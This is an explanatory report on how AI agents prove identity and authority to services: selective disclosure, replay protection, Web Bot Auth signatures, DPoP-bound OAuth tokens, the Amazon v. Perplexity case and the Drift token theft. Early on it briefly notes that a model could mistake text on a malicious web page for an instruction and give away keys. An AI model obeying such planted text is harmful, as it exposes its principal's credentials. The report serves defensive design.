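# What an AI agent should reveal to the services it uses: selective disclosure and replay-protected credentials

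## Agents, services and credentials

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by calling outside services. It sends a request to a website, an API or some other tool, reads the response and decides what to request next. Many services restrict who can use them. A hotel needs to know that the agent is authorized to spend the customer's money, and a search company has to stop one caller from using up its capacity. The agent therefore has to provide some evidence that it should be given access, and that evidence can reveal who it works for, which company runs it or how that company has set it up.

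Selective disclosure lets an agent prove some facts from a signed record and withhold the rest. Replay protection stops anyone who copies such a proof from using it again. The two conflict because the usual defence against copying is a key that the agent keeps and signs with, and if that key never changes, every service can recognise the agent by it.

### The parties, and one travel agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a running program that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. Employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and similar firms wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that produces most of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, the program holds the secret keys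 and the model must never have access to them, because it might mistake text on a malicious web page for an instruction and give the keys away.

The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent's software, and is often not the principal. For example, a traveller may use an agent that runs on a start-up's servers. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services, that these terms do not determine who pays when something goes wrong.

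The other roles come from identity systems for people. An issuer checks some facts, called attributes, and signs them. The signed set is a credential, and whoever keeps it is the holder. To prove something to a service, the holder sends a presentation made from the credential, and the service verifies it.

This report uses the same example throughout. Inês Duarte, who lives in Portugal, wants her agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon. Tern, an invented company, operates the agent. An issuer checks her passport and Tern's registration, then gives the agent a credential with ten attributes.

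| Attribute | Value in the example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's name | Inês Duarte | the principal |
| Country | Portugal | the principal |
| Over 18 | yes | the principal |
| Operator | Tern | the software |
| Model version | 4.1 | the software |
| Permitted actions | search, reserve, pay | the permission |
| Spending limit | €600 | the permission |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2026 | the credential |
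| Serial number | 58203117 | the credential |
| Agent's public key | a long number | the agent's key |

The third row already withholds some information. NIST's *Glossary*, which the US standards institute publishes with its digital identity guidelines, uses "older than 18" as its example of a derived value, which gives a limited fact about a person without revealing their birth date.

The agent uses a public timetable site that shows train times to anyone, a hotel search API that allows each customer 1,000 searches a day, and a hotel that takes the booking and payment. If the agent sends the whole credential to all three, the timetable site receives Inês's name and the amount she has to spend, €600, though it needs neither to show train times.

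### Which software, for whom, and may it?

A service may need to know which software is calling, for whom it acts, or whether it may take a particular action. The first two are matters of authentication and the third is authorisation. The OAuth tokens that Kasselman and colleagues recommend record these separately (OAuth is the common standard for giving software limited access to an account). One field names the agent, another names the user and a third lists what the token permits. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity layer now being built for agents will let websites identify who is visiting, but websites will still have to work out whether to let them in.

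Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish three things that "which software" could mean: the trained model, the agent as configured with its instructions and tools, and the individual process running on a machine at a given moment. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and anyone with the model's weights can copy them. Naming the model version in a credential therefore doesn't show the hotel which running copy made the booking. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the industry, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, what information an agent's identity has to contain and whether that identity should stay fixed or change with the task.

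Heather Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), prompted by the IETF's 127th meeting, gives four reasons for identifying an agent. First, if an agent overspends or buys something it was told not to buy, somebody has to work out who is liable. Second, a service that knows it is dealing with software can send it information in a more convenient form. Third, services have to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones and look after their resources. Fourth, some businesses want to know when they are dealing with an agent because agents that compare prices and pay without seeing advertisements or upgrade offers threaten their business.

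These reasons call for different information, and Flanagan points out that some may not call for identification at all, because a service can often establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who gave it. The hotel needs to know that someone with the right to authorise a €140 payment did so. Knowing that the caller is version 4.1 of Tern's software doesn't establish that. Asking for more also carries a considerable privacy risk, since an agent's dealings can reveal what its principal is trying to achieve and under what constraints. Flanagan imagines a flight search that has to suit a medical condition, stay under a price and get the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out, where no single party to the booking needs all of that information.

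The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter. It requires a unique identifier for every agent, and audit records that hold both that identifier and the user or system that delegated the task. This is partly because much of the draft's machinery comes from companies' internal systems, where the employer already knows everyone involved. But there is also a real disagreement about liability. The law article *How to Count AIs* starts from the moment after an agent has caused harm, when the first question is which AI did it. Proof that some authorised agent made the booking does not answer that question. That does not mean the hotel must have the name in advance, because the issuer could keep the link between credential and person and reveal it after a dispute. This would protect Inês from the hotel but leave her exposed to the issuer.

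Credentials help only with agents that present them, and Loosemore stresses that many agents will not declare themselves. An agent that works inside the customer's own browser may send the same cookies and device signals as the customer would. For such agents, he advises putting limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer.

### Signatures, hashes, tokens and zero-knowledge proofs

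A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. It signs a message by using the private key to compute a number, the signature, from the message. Anyone can check the signature against the message and the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. An issuer signs credentials the same way, with its own key pair.

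A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the data, or find two inputs that produce the same string. A service that has the hash of an attribute can therefore check the attribute when the agent reveals it. But if the attribute has few possible values, such as yes or no for "over 18", the service could hash each value and see which one matches. Adding a random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this.

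A bearer token is a string that works for anyone who has a copy of it. An API key is usually a long-lived bearer token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, criticises the practice of leaving such keys in configuration files and logs where many others can read them. API keys remain very common. Otsuka and colleagues cite 45.6% of organisations as running their agents on shared API keys and 21.9% as treating an agent as a party with its own identity. A shared key gives a crude form of privacy because the service cannot tell which of the sharers is calling, but the service also cannot shut out one of them without shutting out the rest.

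A zero-knowledge proof convinces a service that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol is an example small enough to work through by hand. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 23.

1. The agent's secret is 7. Its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13.
2. To prove that it knows the secret, the agent picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
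3. The service answers with a random challenge, say 3.
4. The agent computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, takes away multiples of 11 (2¹¹ leaves 1, so they make no difference) and sends 3.
5. The service checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8, and it accepts.

The random 4 masks the secret 7 in the agent's answer, provided that the agent never uses the 4 again. Someone without the secret can cheat only by guessing the challenge before sending the first number, which works once in 11 tries here and practically never with numbers of realistic size. The service learns nothing about the secret, because anyone could invent a similar record by choosing the challenge and the answer, then working backwards to the first number. More elaborate equations of the same general kind can prove that a hidden birth date is at least 18 years ago, or that a hidden spending limit covers €140.

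### One captured request

Suppose the agent asks the hotel search API for rooms in Lisbon and attaches a bearer token. Anyone who reads the request in a log can attach the token to their own requests, for Porto or anywhere else, and the API will count them against Inês's quota.

If the agent signs the request instead, the thief can no longer change Lisbon to Porto, but he can resend the identical bytes, and the signature will pass every time. According to NIST's glossary, signatures do not protect against replay. The damage is worse at the hotel, where a signed order to reserve one room for €140, sent five times, may reserve five rooms. The thief can do this without impersonating anyone or gaining any access. NIST's *replay resistance* entry is useful here because it covers retransmitting captured information to produce any "unauthorized effect".

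Services have a handful of defences, and each leaves a gap.

The agent includes an **expiry time** in the signed text, perhaps a minute ahead, after which the request is void. This window must be long enough to allow for differences between clocks, and a program can send many copies of the request in a minute.

The agent names the message's **audience**, the one service that should accept it. The service that receives a request is best placed to capture it, and without a named audience, a dishonest hotel could present the agent's proof to another hotel. Naming the audience does not protect against a second copy sent to the same hotel.

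The service sends a nonce, a value it has never used before, and the agent signs it along with the request. If someone replays an old request, the service rejects it because it contains the wrong nonce. This requires an extra exchange of messages before each request. The nonce should also be hard to predict, or someone with brief access to the agent's key could sign requests containing future nonces and use them later.

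A service can detect replayed requests by keeping a list of the random values it has already received and rejecting any repeat. The agent picks each value itself, which saves the extra exchange needed to get one from the service. Requests need an expiry time so that the service can delete their values once they expire; otherwise the list would grow forever. A service that runs on many machines has to share the list among them, or a thief could replay a request to a different machine.

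With **proof of possession**, the issuer writes the agent's public key into the token or credential, and the service requires a signature from the matching private key. A copied token is then useless by itself, but a thief who captures the signature too can replay both unless the signed text also contains some of the items above.

Practical systems therefore combine several defences against the theft and replay of credentials. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth lists both tokens tied to a sender and tokens tied to an audience as defences against token theft. In *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), the IETF standard for credentials in a common web format, the holder signs a nonce, the audience and a hash of exactly what it is presenting. But services need not require this signature, and Fett, Yasuda and Campbell warn that anyone who has received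 such a credential can pass it on to any service that does not require it. None of these defences helps once a thief has the holder's private key.

### Showing little is different from going unrecognised

The standard by Fett and colleagues also provides a plain form of selective disclosure. The issuer signs salted hashes of the attributes in place of the attributes themselves. The agent sends the signed hashes to every service, and adds the value and the salt only for the attributes it wants to reveal. Suppose that it reveals one attribute to each of two services:

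```
Monday,  hotel search API:  country = Portugal    issuer's signature = 9c41...
Tuesday, hotel:             name = Inês Duarte    issuer's signature = 9c41...
```

Selective disclosure worked on both lines, since each service saw only one of the ten attributes. Unlinkability failed because both services saw the same signature. If the two companies compare records, or if thieves publish both databases, everything the agent searched for on Monday can be linked to a name. Fett and colleagues note that services can recognise the credential even when the holder discloses nothing from it. The agent's public key also makes the credential recognisable, as does its serial number if the issuer leaves it visible.

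Fett and colleagues describe a partial remedy that stops services from linking an agent's visits by comparing credentials. The issuer gives the agent a batch of credentials with the same attributes, each with new salts and a new key, and the agent uses a different one for every service or every visit. The issuer also needs to round or shuffle the times of issue and expiry, because two credentials stamped with the same second are easy to match. The issuer can still link the visits if services forward the credentials, because it will recognise its own signatures. Fett and colleagues note that a government or a large company may be able to make services forward them. To prevent this linking, the agent has to present a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature, instead of the signature itself.

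Cryptography does not help if the disclosed attribute is itself identifying, such as a name or taxpayer number. The content of the agent's requests can also identify Inês, whatever the credential hides. Full unlinkability would also be a problem for the hotel search API, which could not enforce its limit of 1,000 searches a day if every search appeared to come from someone new.

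## Web Bot Auth: requests signed in the operator's name

An agent that uses Web Bot Auth signs its requests so that any website can tell which operator sent them. The operator's name is the same at every site, and the method is not designed to provide unlinkability. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The current version is an IETF draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google.

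Websites have mostly told bots apart by their User-Agent header and IP address. The User-Agent header is a line of text in which the sender names its software, and anyone can copy it. An agent often rents its IP address from a cloud provider that also rents addresses to others. An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site, but Meunier and Major rule this out for agents that may visit any site on the web. With a key pair, Tern can publish one public key for everyone.

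### One signed request

The signature format comes from RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, an IETF standard of February 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. Suppose that at 9:00 on 5 December 2026 Inês's agent asks the timetable site for trains from Porto to Lisbon:

```
GET /trains?from=Porto&to=Lisboa
Host: timetable.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://tern.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
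                 created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;
                 keyid="k7Qe...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mB3x...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request. `Signature-Agent` gives the address where Tern publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, which here are the site's domain name (`@authority`) and the `Signature-Agent` line. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are a minute apart. `keyid` is a hash of Tern's public key, and the tag stops a signature made for another purpose from passing as a Web Bot Auth signature.

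The agent's program writes the listed parts out as text, adds the list itself with its times and key hash, and signs the result:

```
"@authority": timetable.example
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://tern.example"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input)
```

The site builds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone has changed the domain, Tern's address or either time, but it passes if someone has changed "Porto" to "Faro", because the signed text doesn't include the search terms.

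An agent can sign more than this minimum, including the method (whether the request reads a page or submits something), the path, or individual search terms. To protect the body of a request, such as a completed booking form, it has to send and sign a hash of the body. Meunier and Major leave the body out of the minimum because most automated requests only read pages, and a compulsory hash would force agents to hold each upload in memory before sending it. The minimum is adequate for looking up trains, but if an agent signs only the minimum for a hotel booking, anyone who captures the request could change the dates or the room.

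### Finding Tern's key

The timetable site has never dealt with Tern, so it has to find the key itself.

1. It takes Tern's address from the request and fetches a file from a fixed location there, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The encrypted connection assures it that the file really comes from tern.example.
2. The file lists Tern's public keys. The site picks the one whose hash matches `keyid`.
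3. It checks the signature and the expiry time.
4. It stores the list, so that later requests from Tern need no fetch.

The site then identifies Tern by its web address rather than its key. Tern can therefore publish a new key beside the old one and remove the old one later, and every site that already recognizes Tern will continue to do so.

If a site looks up stored keys by their hash alone, an attacker can frame Tern. He first visits the site under his own address, so that it stores his key. Then he signs a request with that key but writes tern.example in the `Signature-Agent` line. The site finds his key, accepts the signature, and attributes whatever he does to Tern. Tern cannot notice, because the site never fetched Tern's list. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

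They define no way to revoke a key. If someone steals Tern's private key, Tern can delete the matching public key from its list, but each site will keep accepting the stolen key until the site's stored copy of the list expires. In Meunier and Major's example response, a copy lasts a day.

### What a thief can do with a copy

The signed domain name works as an audience. A signature made for the timetable site fails at the hotel.

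At the timetable site itself, a copied signature works until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo's (2026) overview for the trade site PPC Land, reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for repeated nonces. If the agent signed only the minimum, the thief can attach the copy to any request to that site, with any path and any body, so the signature works as a short-lived bearer token for that site. The site can limit this by checking the creation time and refusing any signature more than, say, thirty seconds old, whatever expiry the agent chose.

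A nonce is optional, but a site that wants one can refuse the first request and ask for a new signature that includes it. The site must then check and record each nonce in a single step, or two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass. The timetable site has little reason to require nonces, since a repeated search only shows the same trains again. Tern may have more reason to want them, because a thief who resends its requests thousands of times could get Tern blocked.

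In October 2025, Patton (2025) wrote to the IETF's HTTP group that he and Jonathan Hoyland, both Cloudflare engineers, thought the signatures might be too weak for this use. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail. Meunier and Major's draft does not do this. They want signatures to remain valid when proxies forward requests, and a proxy that decrypts a request forwards it over a new connection.

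### What the timetable site learns

Of the ten attributes in the agent's credential, the timetable site learns only the operator. It also sees the search and the IP address, as it would without a signature. It does not learn Inês's name, country or €600 limit. It also can't tell whether anyone asked Tern for this search, since a valid signature shows only that somebody with Tern's key signed the request. Meunier and Major say explicitly that a signature does not show whether the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing. A signature is therefore enough for a public timetable, but not for a hotel booking.

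How well this hides Inês depends on how Tern assigns its keys. If Tern signs for all its customers with one key, the site sees her searches mixed in with theirs, which helps little if Tern has only five customers. If Tern gives each customer a separate key, the site can follow her from visit to visit by the `keyid`, and so can any site that compares records with it. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a person and prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. But operators may have reasons to divide their traffic. Rijo reports that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, signs with its own key and plans separate keys for its customers.

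The signatures can also expose Tern's suppliers. If another company hosts the browser that Tern's agent uses, both companies can sign the same request, and the site then learns which hosting company Tern uses. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets an operator publish a card with its identity, purpose and expected request rate.

### A draft already in use

The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. At the group's meeting in Montréal two weeks later, several participants, including Eric Rescorla, objected and asked it to define the problem and use cases first, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). The group had planned to send a finished specification to the IETF's steering group in April 2026. Instead, it adopted its first draft on 1 September 2026, and that draft expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

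The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, limits the work to sites that mainly serve people. That covers the timetable site but not the hotel search API, though nothing technical prevents the API from checking these signatures. The charter also excludes authenticating end users.

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the standard was finished. Cloudflare has accepted the signatures as proof of a bot's identity since July 2025. The following month it added a category for agents directed by end users, which Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls "signed agents". The platform that runs the agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent payments on the same foundation. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental and advises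 sites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. The security firm DataDome noticed, and few of the requests were signed by the end of that month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. A site that refused every unsigned agent request today would therefore turn away many requests from companies that sign only some of theirs.

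### Why sites want a name

Bots make up about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and, by Cloudflare's count, more than half of all traffic. A site that can identify Tern's requests can set a limit for Tern alone, put Tern on an allow list or a deny list, and audit what Tern's agents did by searching its logs for one address. It can also charge Tern for crawling, which it couldn't do without knowing whose crawler it was. Cloudflare opened a trial of payment for crawling on the same day that it began to accept the signatures.

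Operators stand to gain as well. *reCAPTCHA and agents*, a presentation to the IETF, explained that anti-abuse systems put much of their effort into spotting automation because automation so often means abuse. Agents are therefore "guilty by association" and will need special treatment to succeed. A site can hardly offer it to Tern's agent if any scraper can call itself Tern.

A lasting name also gives an operator a reputation to lose. If Tern's agents overload sites, all of those sites may block Tern, so it has a reason to fix the fault. This works only on operators that want to keep their name. Meunier and Major concede that an operator can abandon one address and set up another, and they do not try to prevent it. An allow list deals with this better than a deny list because it blocks a new address until the site adds it, but it also shuts out honest start-ups that are not yet known.

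### The bots a site would rather not admit

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, warn that signed names would let sites single out and block bots because of what they might find. A government site could block a bot that tracks police activity, housing and employment sites could block bots that check for discrimination, and shops could block price comparison bots. People would also lose the ability to retrieve web pages anonymously with automated tools. Rescorla and Barnes propose that a bot prove only that it belongs to a vetted group, without showing which member it is.

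Meunier and Major answer that signing is voluntary. An agent that does not wish to identify itself should not use their protocol, they write, and a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Voluntary signing protects the housing monitor only while sites still admit unsigned bots. Rescorla and Barnes describe an arrangement in which a site detects bots by their behaviour, such as fetching every page in quick succession, and restricts them until they authenticate. A monitor that has to fetch thousands of listings would be easy to detect, and would then have to either give its name to the company it is investigating or stop fetching listings.

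They acknowledge that their own proposal rules out any control that depends on knowing who misbehaved. A site could still limit how many requests each bot makes, but it could not audit one bot or put it on a deny list. A site can use a deny list to block a bot that overloads it or one that embarrasses the site's owner, and no signature format can allow the first use while preventing the second. The IETF group scheduled forty minutes for each of the two proposals at its July 2026 meeting, six weeks before it adopted the signing draft.

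### Platforms, and the people who use them

Naming only the operator is too coarse for a common case, abuse by a single customer. If one of Tern's customers attacks a site, the site can block Tern, but that also blocks Inês and everyone else who uses it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejected having the signature identify the customer too, arguing that extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to individual users would create an "unacceptable privacy risk". Cloudflare instead wanted sites to limit or block single users through credentials that do not identify them.

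A year later, Cloudflare put more weight on what sites lose, complaining in Bryan Becker's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that agents strip away a site's view of its users. Becker wants sites to be able to recognise a user and hold them accountable as if they had come in person, as *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) recounts. Cloudflare's customers can now use a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for an account, to act against one account behind a shared agent. This solves the problem of the single attacker without using a name. But a code that stays the same also lets a site recognise Inês each time she returns, and if several sites received the same one, they could match their records. Her protection then depends on how widely each code is used, and no longer on how many customers Tern has.

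### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of this assumes the operator is willing to be named. Perplexity, an AI search company, was unwilling, and Amazon sued it.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

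Amazon says that an agent must identify itself and that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service by not doing so. It accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, as Engadget reported in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity has argued publicly that an assistant acts for its user and with the user's permissions, so a shop has no more right to turn it away than to turn away the customer.

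Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both laws concern access to a computer without permission. Amazon did not rely on any general duty of agents to announce themselves. The dispute was therefore about who accesses Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops, and whose permission counts.

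- On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the customers had given theirs, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).
- The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ban while it considered Perplexity's appeal.
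- On 4 August 2026 it lifted the ban. The judges held that the user, with the tool's help, is the one who accesses Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win on these laws. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).
- Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" in its petition to the full court, Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

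The September decision appears to be the latest. If so, as of December 2026 no injunction stops Comet's users from shopping on Amazon through the Assistant, but Amazon's lawsuit is still undecided, because the appeals court ruled only on the temporary ban.

The judges who lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity ruled only on the facts before them and, as Retail Insight Network noted, set no broader principles about agents or about liability under other laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The judges did not decide that an agent may hide what it is, and a shop is still free to block any agent it can detect. The reasoning may not cover Tern, because Comet runs on the customer's own computer, while Inês's agent runs on Tern's servers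 and sends its requests from there. A court could more easily find that Tern is accessing the site.

A Web Bot Auth signature would not have settled the dispute. It would have given Amazon the operator's name in a form nobody could forge, but Amazon had already said it would refuse requests made under that name.

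## OAuth access tokens bound to a key

A Web Bot Auth signature gives a site the operator's name but does not show that any customer asked for the request. An OAuth access token can show this, because the agent gets one only after the customer has approved what it may do. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) ties a token to a key held by the agent.

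### How the agent gets a token

Suppose the hotel takes reservations through an API and Inês has a guest account there. The hotel also runs an authorisation server, which handles logins and issues tokens.

1. The agent calls the API without a token. The API refuses, tells the agent where to find the authorisation server and names the permission it needs, `reserve`.
2. Tern's program opens the hotel's login page in Inês's browser. The link states that Tern is asking, which permission it wants and which API it will call. It also contains the hash of a random value that the program keeps secret.
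3. Inês logs in and approves. Tern never sees her password. The server sends her browser back to Tern with a short code.
4. The program sends the server the code and the random value, and receives an access token. Someone who intercepts the code cannot use it without the random value.

The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking Inês again.

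### What the hotel reads

An access token is often a signed list of fields. It can also be a meaningless string, in which case the API gets the same information from the authorisation server.

```
"iss":       "https://login.hotel.example"   (the issuer)
"aud":       "https://api.hotel.example"     (the audience)
"sub":       "guest-48213"                   (the user)
"client_id": "https://tern.example/agent"    (the client)
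"scope":     "reserve"                       (the permission)
"exp":       1796464800                      (10:00 on 5 December)
```

The hotel learns which software is calling, for which guest, and what that guest has allowed. It does not learn the model version or the €600 limit. How much the `sub` field reveals depends on the authorisation server. In Fett and colleagues' sample token, the field contains an email address, which other services could match with their own records. A guest number that only this hotel uses would be harder to match.

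The token reveals more if several companies share the work. Suppose that Tern's agent hands the booking to a specialist agent run by Gull, another invented company. Under RFC 8693, the IETF's standard for token exchange, Gull can present Tern's token to the authorisation server and receive a new one for its own use. The new token still names Inês as the user, and adds the chain of actors:

```
"sub": "guest-48213",
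"act": { "sub": "https://gull.example/booker",
         "act": { "sub": "https://tern.example/agent" } }
```

The outer `act` names the party now acting, and earlier parties are nested inside it. Under RFC 8693, the hotel is to ignore the earlier parties when it decides whether to allow the request, so Tern's name is there only for the record, but the hotel still learns which supplier Tern uses. The authorisation server can avoid this by issuing a token without the `act` field. The hotel then cannot tell from the token that Gull made the booking, and would have to ask the authorisation server in a dispute.

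### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which services describe tools and agents call them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, makes authorisation optional. For services that use it over the web, the rules include these:

- The agent's software must have a client identifier, preferably the web address of a document that describes it.
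- The agent must name the service it wants to use, both when it asks for the user's approval and when it collects the token.
- The service must check that it is the token's audience, and reject the token otherwise.
- The agent must send the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a service may not pass the token it received on to another service. If the hotel's MCP service has to call a payment company, it needs a separate token.

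These rules make it hard to use a token at the wrong service, but they do little to stop someone from using a stolen copy at the intended one, because the required header contains only `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token. The security document acknowledges that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate, and recommends that tokens expire quickly.

The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 includes finalising DPoP, which binds access tokens to a key, and promoting its use. It also includes standard token exchange for delegation between agents. On 26 November, the protocol's list of proposals showed no DPoP proposal as accepted or final.

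API Evangelist (2026) praises the roadmap for using existing standards, but points out that the current design assumes a person with a browser is there to give consent, even though the caller is increasingly an agent. One optional Model Context Protocol extension lets software get a token with no user present. Such a token could show the hotel that Tern has access, but not that Inês approved anything.

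### The Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy business records from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held them because they gave Drift access to customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the security firm Mandiant's findings. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens.

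*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce from 8 to at least 18 August. They searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon cloud keys. On 9 August, they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

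Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reported that the attackers first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August. They spent several days counting records and checking how much data they could take through the API, then copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

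Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of IP addresses. The attackers connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and Salesforce still accepted the tokens. This suggests they were ordinary bearer tokens, not tied to Drift's machines. Cloudflare recommends restricting such connections by IP address, which would have blocked the attackers, but this is harder to do for agents that run on rented servers and change addresses often.

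### The fields of a DPoP proof

DPoP ties the token to a key instead of an address. Tern's program creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it collects the access token, it sends a short signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key. The authorisation server checks the signature and writes a hash of the public key, its thumbprint, into the token:

```
"cnf": { "jkt": "Vw3k..." }
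```

From then on, the agent has to send a new proof with every request. At 9:00 it reserves a room, and the proof contains:

```
"jwk":   (the agent's public key)
"htm":   "POST"
"htu":   "https://api.hotel.example/reservations"
"iat":   1796461200
"jti":   "q8Vt..."
"ath":   "Lr5x..."
"nonce": "h27c..."
```

The hotel's API checks the signature with the public key in the proof, and then checks each field.

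| Field | What it contains | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | the agent's public key | signing with some other key, because its hash has to match the thumbprint in the token |
| `htm` | the request's method | using a proof made for reading a page to submit a booking |
| `htu` | the address, without any search terms | using the proof at another address |
| `iat` | the time of creation | using the proof long afterwards |
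| `jti` | a random identifier, new for each proof | using the proof twice, if the API keeps a list |
| `ath` | a hash of the access token | attaching the proof to a different token |
| `nonce` | a value that the API recently supplied, if it uses nonces | using a proof that someone prepared in advance |

The token hash matters when one key is used for several customers. If Tern used the same key for Inês and another guest, then without the hash, a thief who had both tokens could attach the proof for Inês's reservation to the other guest's token, and the room would go on the other guest's account.

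### Three replays

Suppose a thief finds the 9:00 request, with its token and proof, in a log, and that the hotel accepts each proof for 60 seconds.

The attacker first tries the token and proof at another hotel's API. The proof's `htu` field contains the first hotel's address, so the second hotel rejects the proof, and he cannot edit the field without breaking the signature. The same check stops him from using the proof at a different address on the first hotel's API, such as the one for cancellations. But the check works only at services that support DPoP. Fett and colleagues expect that an older service would ignore the thumbprint and treat the token as a bearer token. In that case, only the audience field can stop him.

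At 9:00:20 he sends the request to the original address again. The method, address, token hash and public key are correct, and the proof is twenty seconds old. Unless the API has kept the `jti` value from the first request, it will make a second reservation. Fett and colleagues allow services to keep a list of used `jti` values but do not require it, because sharing the list among many machines may be impractical. After 9:01 the API rejects the copy because its creation time is too old.

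In the third attempt, the hotel replaces its nonce at 9:00:30 and the thief tries at 9:00:40, while the proof's creation time is still acceptable. The API refuses the request because the proof contains the old nonce, and it sends back the new one. The thief can't use the new nonce, because he would need the private key to sign a proof containing it. If the hotel keeps accepting recent nonces for a while, as the standard permits, he has that much longer to use the old proof.

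Nonces also stop an attack that the time check does not prevent. Someone who controls the agent's machine for an hour can sign proofs dated next week and take them away. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and later uses them elsewhere, outside the bank's audit controls. He cannot do this if each proof must contain a nonce he cannot predict. Nonces add little overhead, because the API can include the next one in its answer to a successful request, and the agent needs an extra exchange only when it has no current nonce.

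### What remains exposed

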